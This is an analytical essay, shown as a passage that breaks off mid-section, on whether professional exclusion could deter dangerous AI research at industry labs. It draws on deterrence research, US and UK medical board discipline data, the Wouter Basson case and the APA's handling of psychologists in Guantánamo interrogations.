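# Can professional exclusion deter dangerous AI research when industry labs set the norms?

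## What professional exclusion is and when it could deter

Professional exclusion is a penalty in which a profession or research community bars a person or institution from practice, membership, publication or funding. For example, medical boards revoke doctors' licences, associations of psychologists and engineers expel members, research agencies cut off grants, and conferences reject papers. The practice is well established in medicine but limited in computing, where no US state requires researchers to have a licence to train AI models.

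The case for using professional exclusion in AI usually starts from a comparison with doctors. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argued that developers who object to harmful work have to choose between their conscience and their job, and that a binding professional code like medicine's would free them from that choice. They had discrimination, surveillance and autonomous weapons in mind. The same idea could apply to dangerous AI research, meaning work that someone judges to add materially to the risk of large-scale harm, though people disagree about who should judge and by what standard. Most of this research happens at frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and a penalty that would deter a family doctor may do little to deter their staff.

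### The forms of exclusion

A licence is legal permission to practise a profession. In the United States, a state board grants and can revoke it, and practising without one is an offence. A doctor who loses his licence cannot legally treat patients in that state, even if a hospital wants to employ him. He can still teach, run a laboratory, advise a drug company or apply to another state's board for a licence.

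Certification is a private body's statement that a person is qualified. The American Board of Internal Medicine, for instance, certifies specialists. A doctor who loses her certificate can still practise legally, but many hospitals and insurers require one, so she can lose jobs and patients.

Expulsion from a membership body is an even weaker sanction, because the member loses only a title, a vote and a place in the directory. An expelled psychologist can still see clients if she keeps her state licence.

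Funders have a different hold. A government agency or a foundation can refuse grants to a researcher or to her whole university, sometimes for a fixed number of years. The work stays legal, and anyone who finds private money can carry on with it. (Ranking these by force is a rough business: a biologist with one main funder would much sooner lose her membership card than her grant.)

Venue exclusion means that a conference or journal refuses to review or publish work by a person or institution. Its bluntest form is desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without full review. The author can still post the paper on a preprint server the same day. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, remarked that by the time a machine learning conference opens, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

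In informal shunning, colleagues stop hiring someone, inviting her or writing papers with her. No official body imposes it, there is no hearing or set end date, and she can legally do everything she could do before. It has the least legal force of any form of exclusion but may not have the least effect. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research on crime, points out that informal consequences such as censure by friends and loss of standing may far exceed the formal penalty, and that an arrest can set them off whatever a court does later. A public accusation would be the professional equivalent of an arrest.

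### Deterring, disabling and stating a norm

Deterrence prevents an act through the threat of punishment, while incapacitation prevents further acts by removing a person's means to commit them. When a board revokes the licence of a surgeon who operates drunk, it incapacitates him, because he can no longer operate even if no other surgeon hears of the case. The revocation also deters if surgeons who hear of it avoid operating drunk for fear of losing their own licences.

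How much incapacitation achieves depends on who takes the person's place. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on how people respond to the risk of punishment, cites an estimate that locking offenders up lowers the general crime rate by only about 6%, because someone else usually takes the opportunity. A jailed drug dealer, for example, is easy to replace. Barring a surgeon who operates drunk is different, because the hospital will want a sober replacement. A lab that loses a researcher from a risky project will want a similar replacement, so barring individuals should stop such research only where the skill is very rare.

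A professional association can also use a penalty to state a norm. Expelling a long-retired member doesn't stop him from doing any work and does him little harm, but it shows everyone else what the profession will not accept. Such statements may influence conduct more than they seem to. According to Tyler, people obey rules more because they believe the authority is entitled to make them than because they fear punishment, and that belief rests largely on fair procedure, in which the accused gets a hearing and neutral judges explain their decision. He also warns that penalties can undermine the motives they are meant to reinforce, since people may come to see a penalty as something they can accept in exchange for breaking the rule. A profession that wanted to influence conduct mainly through its members' consciences would design its discipline differently from one that wanted to frighten them.

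### The basic model

The threat of exclusion deters a person when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that punishment follows the act, L is the loss it brings and G is the gain from the act, over and above what the person would get by refraining.

Suppose a project is worth $1 million more to a researcher over her career than the best harmless alternative, and exclusion would cost her $4 million. The threat works if she thinks the chance of being excluded is above 25%. If exclusion would cost her only $500,000, even the certainty of it would not deter her, because she would still come out $500,000 ahead. The threat can work only if the loss is larger than the gain.

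Tyler stresses that people respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs a good deal from the actual risk, so the p that matters for deterrence is the perceived one. An enforcer can benefit from this difference for a while. Tyler cites a 1982 study in which publicity about a crackdown on drunken driving reduced offences until drivers realised that the actual risk was still low and resumed their earlier behaviour. Discipline that a profession keeps secret can raise p only for the person it punishes.

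In theory, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable, so a 10% chance of losing $5 million should deter as much as a 50% chance of losing $1 million. In a model of crime policy, Durlauf and Nagin hold constant the probability of punishment multiplied by the length of the prison sentence, and ask which mix of the two a policymaker should choose. Evidence on real offenders suggests that the mix matters a lot.

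### Certainty against severity

Cesare Beccaria, the Italian founder of deterrence theory, argued in the eighteenth century that the certainty of punishment makes a stronger impression than its cruelty. Nagin largely agrees from his reading of modern research, but he attributes deterrence more to the certainty of getting caught than to anything that happens afterwards.

He bases the part about severity on five studies that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay court-ordered fines. Another compared Californians with two "strikes", who faced a very long sentence for a third, with similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the two-strike group, but the harm of the added years in prison probably far outweighed that benefit.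 The other three studies found little or no effect. Long federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida barely changed when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. Young men in a national survey raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached that age, but there was no convincing change in what they reported doing.

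Nagin concludes that making punishment more severe has diminishing returns as a deterrent. An offence must have some unpleasant consequence, but lengthening an already long prison sentence deters little more, and possibly no more. If the same is true of professions, introducing a one-year suspension where there was no penalty should deter far more than replacing that suspension with a lifetime ban.

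The National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, gives the same advice in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), with the added reason that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. The publication draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it is evidence of official acceptance more than independent confirmation.

None of this makes deterrence strong. Tyler reports that the link between perceived risk and offending ranges from modest to negligible, and that in one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Following the criminologist Raymond Paternoster, he adds that a risk seems to have little or no influence on behaviour when its likelihood is below around 30%. An enforcer who catches few people and compensates by harshly punishing whoever happens to get caught ends up with what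 Mark Kleiman called "random draconianism", a term the Niskanen Center has adopted.

Evidence from car thieves and drug users may be a poor guide to how scientists behave. Professionals plan their acts and have careers to lose, and Tyler notes that deterrence works better on economically motivated crimes than on those committed in the heat of the moment, which favours exclusion. Research on companies is closer to the case of AI labs and less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and not consistently across types of study. Laws and punitive sanctions, each taken alone, did not. Combinations of approaches deterred both companies and the individuals in them. The paper suggests that regular inspections with some cooperation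 or teaching built in may have a substantial effect, but a professional body that can only punish cannot carry out inspections.

### Six conditions

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the police catch an offender and the chance of conviction once they have. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of punishment. The chance of professional exclusion depends on four such probabilities, and the loss it causes depends on two more factors, so there are six conditions for exclusion to deter.

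1. The body's rules reach the person. An association can expel only its members, and a board can discipline only people who hold its licence.
2. The offence is defined. A researcher cannot fear punishment for "dangerous" work if nobody can tell her beforehand whether hers counts.
3. Somebody sees violations. Patients can complain about a surgeon, but a training run inside a company has few outside witnesses.
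4. The body is willing to punish. Its officers may be the accused's colleagues, may share her view of the work, or may fear a lawsuit.
5. The loss is heavy, which at the least means heavier than the gain.
6. There is no way round the penalty, such as another state, another funder or an employer who does not care.

The chance of punishment, p, is the product of four probabilities: reach, definition, detection and will. If each has a 70% chance of holding, p is 24%, which is below Paternoster's floor. To raise p to 30%, each would need about a 74% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured where the floor lies for professionals, but p can be low even when each of the four conditions is fairly likely to hold.

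For a given researcher and project, reach and definition are usually yes-or-no conditions rather than probabilities, and the researcher usually knows whether each is met. A licensing board's diligence and severity don't matter to a researcher who holds no licence.

L is smaller if the researcher can get around the penalty. Suppose the researcher who stood to lose $4 million could earn back $3 million at a firm that doesn't care that she was excluded. Her loss would then be $1 million, exactly what the project was worth to her, so even certain punishment would leave her no worse off for having done it.

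Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A committee that would readily suspend a colleague for six months may demand overwhelming proof before it ends her career, so a harsher penalty can make the committee less willing to impose it. Given what Nagin found about severity, the harsher penalty seems likely to deter less.

Incapacitation works only if the excluded person cannot continue the work elsewhere and nobody replaces her. Unlike deterrence, it does not require her to fear anything or even to know the rules.

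### Who does frontier AI research

Industry's dominance depends on what one counts, and the differences matter for exclusion.

The imbalance between industry and academia is greatest for models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia produced one, five were collaborations between industry and academia, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI alone produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count covers a hand-picked list rather than every model, but no plausible correction would put universities back in the lead.

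Academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry wrote 11.5%. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while companies' share of notable models kept rising. Conferences and journals therefore have the most power over people who do not train frontier models. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outsiders often have little to inspect if they want to know how a company built its model.

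Computing power falls somewhere between the two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The shift may be larger, since companies are less likely to publish details of their machines. But universities can also rent computing power they don't own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

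Those owners are not the same as the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the labs themselves were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
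|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at roughly 16 million, so the five labs would have about 38% of it, or more if new chips take longer to come into service. Epoch AI's own guess is "probably still under half", though OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry as a whole. The remaining computing power could make exclusion by a profession less effective, because there are other places to work, but it could also help, because not all of those places belong to the companies whose conduct is in question.

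The figures for people are the least one-sided. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 went into industry and 145 into academia, according to Stanford HAI. Two years earlier the numbers were 280 and 79. Industry's share of those going into industry, academia or government fell from 77% to 65%. (Stanford HAI's report lists the share as flat in its highlights, but in its chart the number stayed roughly flat and the share dropped.) Companies still hire about twice as many new AI PhDs as academia does, but all of these PhDs first spent years in a university, which gives the academic community an influence over future lab staff that it lacks over the labs' models.

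### What it means for labs to set the norms

In medicine, bodies outside the hospital decide who may practise and what counts as misconduct, whereas at a frontier AI lab the employer decides most such questions.

Each company writes its own safety framework, which sets out the precautions needed for models with particular abilities. Its managers choose the thresholds and who checks whether a model has crossed them. The company also sets its own hiring standards. It can decide whether to require a doctorate, and it can hire someone whom a conference has barred. Researchers currently need permission only from the lab, though proposals to license developers would change that.

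Former staff have spoken most freely about publication rules. Transformer reports that from about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they tightened limits on what employees could publish. One former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. He thought the process influenced which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that will never be published. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is testimony from a few people about one company, and it is not unusual for employers to review papers. But a company that decides which research is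 published also has a large say in which violations a professional body could find out about.

Safety research is also moving from universities to AI companies and to non-profits that have more money and work faster, according to Transformer. The people best placed to say that a line of research is dangerous therefore often work for a company pursuing it.

An employer's own penalties and rewards enter the model through G. A researcher who refuses a dangerous project may lose her job, so the gain from going along includes keeping that job, its pay and whatever else the lab offers. Tyler observes that in workplaces, where people get both rewards and sanctions, the rewards usually have the stronger effect. A professional body has hardly any rewards to offer. The employer's threat is also more certain, because a manager notices a refusal the same day, while a professional body has to get through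 all four links of its chain before it can penalize a researcher who agreed to the project.

Strümke and colleagues argue that if a code binds the whole profession, a developer can refuse safely, because another member is highly unlikely to agree to do what she would not. They also suggest that companies would escape the pressure to compete by cutting ethical corners if none of them could find willing developers. The argument is sound only if people outside the profession can't do the work. A hospital that fires a surgeon for refusing an operation has to find another licensed surgeon to perform it, but an AI company can replace a developer with a physicist, who needs no license.

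## How often medical boards catch and remove doctors

A US medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, the strongest penalty available to any professional body. Its rules apply to every practising doctor in the state, and for most of them, losing a licence would far outweigh the gain from one act of misconduct. If boards still fail to deter misconduct, the most likely reasons are that nobody sees the violation or that the board does little about it.

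### From complaint to order

Medical boards mostly wait for somebody to complain. The North Carolina Medical Board opened 3,938 cases in 2025, 76% more than in 2020, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Of these, 2,383 began with complaints from patients or other members of the public. Another 408 came from other states' orders, 381 from the board's own field investigators and 248 from malpractice cases. Most of the rest came from what doctors disclosed when they applied for or renewed a licence.

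Investigators, lawyers and medical staff then examine the case. If they find too little evidence of a violation, the board takes no formal action. If the evidence is limited or there are mitigating circumstances, it can send a private letter of concern, as it did 459 times in 2025. It reserves public orders for cases with clear evidence of a serious departure from accepted standards.

The board closed 3,842 cases in 2025 and took 230 adverse public actions, half of which were only letters or reprimands. In 56 of the public actions, the licensee lost or surrendered the licence, or had it suspended or limited. Ten of those were revocations, about one for every 384 cases closed. Private letters outnumbered public actions two to one, but they can deter only the people who receive them.

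A doctor who contests a disciplinary case can make it last for years. In one case that the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2024) reviewed, the state's licensing bureau issued an order in September 2019, but the board did not suspend the doctor until October 2023, after a hearing examiner made findings of fact. The court upheld the suspension.

### The national count

Since September 1990, boards, hospitals and professional societies have had to report certain penalties to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register. Insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf. Hospitals must consult the register before they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. Boards can choose whether to consult it, and the public can see only a version without names.

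Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, used that version to compare boards for the consumer group Public Citizen. They counted serious disciplinary actions, meaning those that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions, restrictions and surrenders during an investigation. They left out probation because boards can't enforce most of its conditions. For each board, they divided the average number of serious actions per year over the three years by the number of doctors it licensed in 2022.

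The 64 boards took 1,289 serious actions in 2021, 1,250 in 2022 and 1,196 in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. The average for 2021–2023 was 0.81 a year for every 1,000 doctors. Among the 54 boards with at least 5,000 licensees, Ohio's had the highest rate, 1.82, and Indiana's the lowest, 0.17. The pandemic may have depressed the numbers, and the study could not correct for it. North Carolina, one of the states with more recent figures, took 56 actions in 2025, or 0.86 per 1,000 licensees. Its rate in 2021–2023 was 0.64, but the newer figure includes physician assistants.

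At a rate of 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, about 2.8% of doctors would face one during a 35-year career, assuming no doctor faced more than one. The share would be about 6% at Ohio's rate and 0.6% at Indiana's.

These rates are per licence, though, and many doctors hold several. A third of North Carolina's licensed physicians are based out of state. A doctor with three licences counts as three licensees, and as three disciplined doctors if the other two boards copy the first board's order. Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* describes an academic study of 2010–2014 that divided by the number of practising doctors instead. It found 1.15 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, which would come to 4% over a career.

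### The risk per offence

These percentages don't measure p, the chance that punishment follows an offence, because p also depends on how many doctors offend. If one doctor in 1,000 commits a serious offence each year, a rate of 0.81 per 1,000 doctors means that boards punish 81% of offenders, and hardly anyone would take the risk. If ten in 1,000 offend, the same rate means that boards punish 8%, far below Paternoster's floor of about 30%.

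A list of probable offenders drawn up by someone other than the board would help, and the data bank holds two. Oshel and Steinbrook report that hospitals and similar organisations had restricted the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. State boards had ever taken action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8% of those doctors. The figure was 54.1% for the 933 whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety.

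The other list covers 9,837 doctors with five or more malpractice payments since 1990, and boards had never acted against 75% of them. This is weaker evidence, because some specialties attract many more claims than others and insurers sometimes settle claims they might have won. The hospital figures are stronger evidence, because colleagues had seen the problem, judged it serious and put it on record, and boards still acted in only about half of those cases.

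So p looks low. If hospitals sanctioned half of all serious offenders, and boards heard only of those offenders and acted on half of them, p would be 25%. Boards also hear of offenders from other sources, mainly patients, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be much lower, because nobody knows how many offenders hospitals miss, and many board actions are mild.

### Are the boards responsible for the differences?

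Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the gap between Ohio and Indiana to the boards because they see no reason to think that doctors behave worse in one state than in the other, though they assume this rather than measure it. The press release, Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards' Enforcement Against Doctor Misconduct Appears 'Dangerously Lax'*, also openly presumes that a board that takes more actions is doing a better job. But a board could punish too much, and John Harris, an author of the academic study, told Gavin that nobody knows the right rate.

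Ohio's medical board took 290 serious actions against doctors in three years, while Indiana's took 16. At Ohio's rate, Indiana's board would have taken about 175. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and Indiana's doctors are unlikely to misbehave at only one-eleventh the rate of Ohio's.

Changes over time are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the study of 2010–2014, Delaware had the highest rate of serious actions, 2.71 per 1,000, and New York the lowest, 0.64. In 2021–2023 New York's board ranked 12th and Delaware's 51st. The conduct of a state's doctors is unlikely to change that much in ten years. But the two studies used different methods, and Delaware's later rate rests on only seven actions in three years, so chance may have contributed to its drop.

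The register's figures for Pennsylvania conflict with the state's own. It shows 30 serious actions by the state's main medical board in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, a trend that Oshel and Steinbrook call "particularly alarming". They checked the zero with the data bank, which confirmed it and listed the state's boards as complying with the reporting rules. But according to the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026), the board imposed five revocations and 17 suspensions in 2023 and accepted 11 surrenders.

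Some of those 33 penalties fell on midwives, therapists and others whom the same board licenses. But the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Disciplinary Actions* (2023), which covers July of that year, lists two doctors whose licences the board revoked and one who permanently gave his up, all after felony convictions, so the zero is a gap in reporting.

A rough correction is possible. For 2021 and 2022 the register has 43 serious actions against doctors, while the board counted 90 revocations, suspensions and surrenders among all its licensees. If the same ratio held in 2023, about 16 doctors are missing. Adding them would raise Pennsylvania's rate from 0.26 to about 0.35 and move it from 52nd place to about 50th. So the most alarming number in the study is wrong, but the board still looks lax. (Its own count of the three penalties rose to 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025.)

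Orders that copy another state's action also distort the comparison. The only two removals listed in DC Health's *Medicine Disciplinary Actions 2026* (2026) followed action by Maryland, one over sexual relationships with patients and the other over alcohol. A board whose licensees often work elsewhere can add to its count of actions without detecting anything itself. But none of these flaws comes close to explaining the elevenfold gap between the extremes, and the claim that the boards themselves cause most of it is probably right. The exact rank of boards in the middle of the table means little.

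### Why boards act on so little

A complaint-based system works best when victims know that something went wrong and who did it. A patient can report a doctor who groped her, but she may never find out that he gave her treatment she didn't need. In that case, the witnesses are his colleagues and staff. Farid Fata, a Michigan cancer doctor who gave patients needless chemotherapy, continued for two years after the state closed an investigation of him. He stopped when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2013 and federal authorities acted.

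Employers are often the first to know about a problem with a doctor, and they can keep the doctor's name off the register. Oshel and Steinbrook describe hospitals that let a doctor resign just before an investigation begins, so that there is nothing to report. Some malpractice payments also go unreported under the "corporate shield", which matters more now that most American doctors work for hospitals or health systems.

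Boards ignore much of what is reported to the data bank. For $2.50 per doctor per year, a board can have the data bank send it each new report within 24 hours. In 2023, 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in this service, and seven of the state boards also hadn't looked up a single name.

Medical boards need to see violations before they can act on them, but a board that sees them can still let them pass. Oshel and Steinbrook support the view that better information would bring more discipline by saying that the boards that enrol nearly all their doctors, except Wyoming's, are among the twenty highest-ranked. This is wrong according to their own table. Of those boards, Massachusetts's ranks 38th and Florida's osteopathic board ranks 28th, three others are too small to rank, and Wyoming's, the stated exception, ranks 13th.

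Money is part of the reason. North Carolina's board gets 96% of its income from licence fees. In its last budget year it took in $16.2 million and spent $18.7 million. It had to double its complaint-handling staff to clear a backlog. The Medical Board of California has been repaying loans from other state funds, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*.

Oshel also blames physicians' dominance of the boards, The Hospitalist reported. Ten of North Carolina's 13 board members are clinicians. Sympathy for a colleague's livelihood could plausibly make them lenient, but doctors' peers were also behind the restrictions in the hospital figures, so sympathy alone may not explain the boards' leniency. Hospitals may be stricter because they have to work with the dangerous surgeon and may have to pay for his mistakes, while board members do not.

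Some boards can discipline a doctor only if they have "clear and convincing" evidence of misconduct. Public Citizen wants boards to use a lower standard of proof, that misconduct is more likely than not. *Learning from Leading Peers* (2025), an interview study of seven boards, starts from a list of 56 recommended policies that boards have not widely adopted.

### The British system

The United Kingdom has one national register of doctors and separates investigation from judgment. The General Medical Council screens each concern, investigates the serious ones and passes the evidence to two case examiners, one medically qualified and one lay. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor or refer the case to an independent tribunal. Both the doctor and the council can appeal against the tribunal's decision in court.

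In 2025, tribunals struck off 48 doctors, suspended 68 and put conditions on seven, according to the General Medical Council's *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*. The council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) also gives figures for that year.

| 2025 | North Carolina | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People on the register | 65,005 | 410,566 |
| Cases opened or concerns screened | 3,938 | 13,465 |
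| Share from patients and the public | 61% | 80% |
| Suspensions | 19 | 68 |
| Licences revoked or doctors struck off | 10 | 48 |

The 123 British tribunal penalties come to 0.30 per 1,000 doctors, well under half the American rate, but the American count also includes negotiated restrictions, surrenders and emergency orders. Adding the British equivalents (60 agreed restrictions, 25 voluntary removals and 284 interim orders) brings the rate to 1.2 per 1,000, though this counts some doctors twice. It is therefore unclear which country is stricter.

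Both depend on complaints from outside. Only 190 of the 13,465 British concerns came from employers. The process is also slow. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that cases took a median of 95 weeks in the year to September 2025, down from a peak of 134, and that 180 cases had been open for three years or more.

### What doctors lose their licences for

Most discipline is for how doctors treat patients or for crimes already proved in court. In North Carolina, the most common causes of adverse public action in 2025 were quality of care (99 actions), prescribing (44) and medical records (36). Sexual misconduct was a cause in 20 actions, felony convictions in 17, and alcohol or drugs in 16. Some actions had more than one cause.

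Dishonesty made up 27% of the allegations British tribunals heard against doctors in 2025, and sexual misconduct made up 18%, according to *Third of sexual misconduct allegations against doctors at tribunals from colleagues* (Dean, 2026). More than a third of the sexual misconduct allegations came from colleagues, about as many as from patients, so insiders do report misconduct when they are the victims.

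North Carolina does not list research among its causes for disciplining doctors, and the General Medical Council does not include it in its examples of serious concerns. One or two research cases may be counted under "other unprofessional" conduct or dishonesty. Complaints usually come from patients, but a person harmed by a doctor's research may never have been a patient and may not know the doctor's name. Boards have little practice judging research.

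### Whether discipline changes behaviour

Suspension usually removes doctors from practice only temporarily. Healthcare Management's *Sexual misconduct rulings for doctors 'too lenient', research finds* reports on a study of 222 British tribunal cases from 2023–2024. Of the proven sexual misconduct cases, 65% ended with the doctor struck off and 35% with a short suspension. Nearly a quarter of the penalties for sexual misconduct were milder than the General Medical Council had asked for, and none was harsher.

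There is little evidence on how often doctors face repeat complaints. *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*, from Becker's ASC Review, summarises a 2024 Medscape survey of American doctors. Nearly one in four had been investigated, and 5% had been the subject of more than one complaint. If complaints were spread among doctors at random, about 3% would have had two or more. The survey therefore provides no evidence that a first complaint makes a second less likely. But some doctors work in riskier fields, which could hide a real improvement among those whom boards investigate.

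In the same survey, 38% said that board complaints affected their dealings with patients a little, and 24% said a lot. An investigation may well hurt a doctor even when it leads to no discipline, much as Nagin found with arrests. It is unclear whether this makes doctors safer, since a frightened doctor may simply keep fuller notes or avoid difficult patients.

The state rankings can't show whether discipline deters other doctors, because they count punishments but not offences. The main assumption behind them, that the underlying rate of misconduct is the same across states, also fits badly with deterrence. If a tenfold difference in enforcement had much effect on conduct, Ohio's doctors should behave noticeably better than Indiana's. So either discipline deters little at these levels, or the boards differ even more than the rankings suggest.

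### Wouter Basson

Wouter Basson, a South African cardiologist, is one of the few doctors to face discipline over weapons research. In the 1980s and early 1990s he ran Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological warfare programme. MyJoyOnline reported that the charges against him included making and supplying drugs for kidnappings, providing suicide pills and arming mortars with tear gas.

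The High Court in Pretoria acquitted him in 2002, and the state's appeals had failed by September 2005, according to the Mail & Guardian. The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which registers the country's doctors, reviewed the judgment only after that, to see whether it had grounds to proceed with its own inquiry.

In December 2013 the conduct committee of the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) found Wouter Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct on four charges. *Dr Wouter Basson* (Hugo, 2013) sets out the committee's reasons. The council called the finding a "watershed moment" in *Dr Wouter Basson found guilty of unprofessional conduct* (HPCSA). Hearings on the penalty began in January 2015, but the committee never imposed a penalty that stood. MedicalBrief, a South African medical newsletter, reported that the High Court ruled that two of the committee's three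 members should have recused themselves, and that the Constitutional Court dismissed the council's appeal. The case had taken eight years and cost 20 million rand, and the High Court described it in a judgment as a "comedy of errors". Basson continued to treat patients in the Western Cape.

The council then restarted its disciplinary proceedings. Basson asked the High Court to halt them permanently, arguing that he had acted as a soldier and not as a doctor and that the council had delayed for 20 years. The South African Medical Association called for his expulsion from the register (MedicalBrief, *SAMA calls for expulsion of Wouter Basson from register*). The court refused Basson's request, so the case can continue (Venter, *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings*).

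Delay can end a disciplinary case. *Doctor escapes alleged rape hearing due to 5-year delay* (Kakelo, August 2026) reports that Namibia's High Court permanently released a psychiatrist from disciplinary proceedings over alleged rape and indecent assault because the proceedings had taken five years.

South Africa's council had the record of Basson's criminal trial, so detection was not the problem. The obstacles were a dispute over whether its rules covered work for the military, a badly chosen panel, and the passage of time. Basson was 75 when the court refused his request to stay the proceedings, so striking him off now would shorten his career by a few years at most.

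## Psychologists, interrogation and the will to punish

South Africa's council at least tried to punish Wouter Basson. The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, charged none of its members who helped to interrogate prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, even though it had a leaked interrogation log and later a Senate report. The Defense Department wanted psychologists for that work and was one of their largest employers in the country, so the case is a good test of whether a profession will punish its members for doing what a powerful employer asks.

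### What the association could take away

The American Psychological Association had 79,796 members in 2014, according to its *APA Membership Statistics*. Its Ethics Committee can recommend a reprimand, a censure, an agreed resignation or expulsion, and the board of directors decides. Expulsion is the most severe penalty the association can impose, according to its *Complaints Regarding APA Members*.

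In the 1990s, members complained that the association's Ethics Office was too aggressive. In 2000, the board hired Stephen Behnke as the new ethics director to make education the priority. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), which the association commissioned from the law firm Sidley Austin, found that the Ethics Committee investigated about 50 cases a year in 1995–2000 and only two a year by the end of the period it studied.

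To investigate a complaint, staff did little more than read what the complainant and the accused sent in. The rules let them approach other witnesses, but none of the investigators could remember ever interviewing anyone. Behnke and his deputy said that the office was small and busy, but a former investigator said that she had cut her week to three days and eventually resigned because there was "nothing to do".

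The American Psychological Association shows its notice of expulsions only to current members, but the number can be roughly estimated. Members can lose their membership automatically after a state board acts against them. *Reported Disciplinary Actions for Psychologists* (2026), a count by the psychology boards' own association, ASPPB, lists 56 revocations in the United States and Canada in 2021–2025, or about 11 a year. If each of these led to expulsion, and both of the yearly cases did too, the association would expel about 13 members a year, or one in 6,000. That is about a fifth of the rate at which medical boards take serious action against doctors. The true number could be lower, because some psychologists who lose a licence are not members, or higher, because other board penalties can also lead to expulsion.

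Membership bodies normally expel few people. The American Psychiatric Association, a separate organisation for doctors, expelled 27 members from 1972 to 1983, or about two a year.

### The task force of 2005

By early 2005, newspapers had reported that psychologists were helping with abusive interrogations, and the association set up a task force on ethics and national security, known as PENS. Most of its members came from the military or intelligence agencies. After a three-day meeting in June, the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators as long as they took no part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The board adopted the report in an emergency vote, without waiting for the Council of Representatives, the association's governing body.

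The prohibition was weaker than it sounds, because the Bush administration had defined torture very narrowly and described its treatment of prisoners as humane. The few members from outside the Defense Department asked for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions but did not get them. One draft would have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist on the task force, handwrote a replacement for that passage without the ban, and the final version used his wording.

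The Coalition for Ethical Psychology objected in *A Resolution to Annul the APA's PENS Report* that the task force had ignored its instruction to look into the specific reports of abuse. Summers, Pelton and colleagues added in a formal complaint to the APA that Defense Department officials received the report before the Council had time to read it, and that the Army put it into its 2006 procedures for psychologists who advise interrogators.

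At the association, a clear definition and a willingness to punish were linked, because Behnke drafted the vague rule and also ran the office that would have had to enforce it. The simple model of deterrence treats them as separate conditions.

### The complaint against John Leso

John Leso, an Army psychologist, served from June 2002 to January 2003 on the first team of mental health staff to advise interrogators at Guantánamo. In October 2002 he and a psychiatrist, Paul Burney, wrote a memo proposing three levels of pressure. The second included isolation for up to 30 days and interrogations lasting 20 hours. The third, for prisoners who still resisted, included making them believe they might die and exposing them to cold until they shivered. Two months later Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved most of the techniques.

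Interrogators used many of them on Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom they questioned for up to 20 hours almost every day for nearly two months. The official in charge of the Guantánamo military commissions later refused to send him to trial because his treatment met the legal definition of torture. The leaked log, which Time magazine published in 2005, lists Leso as present at some of the sessions.

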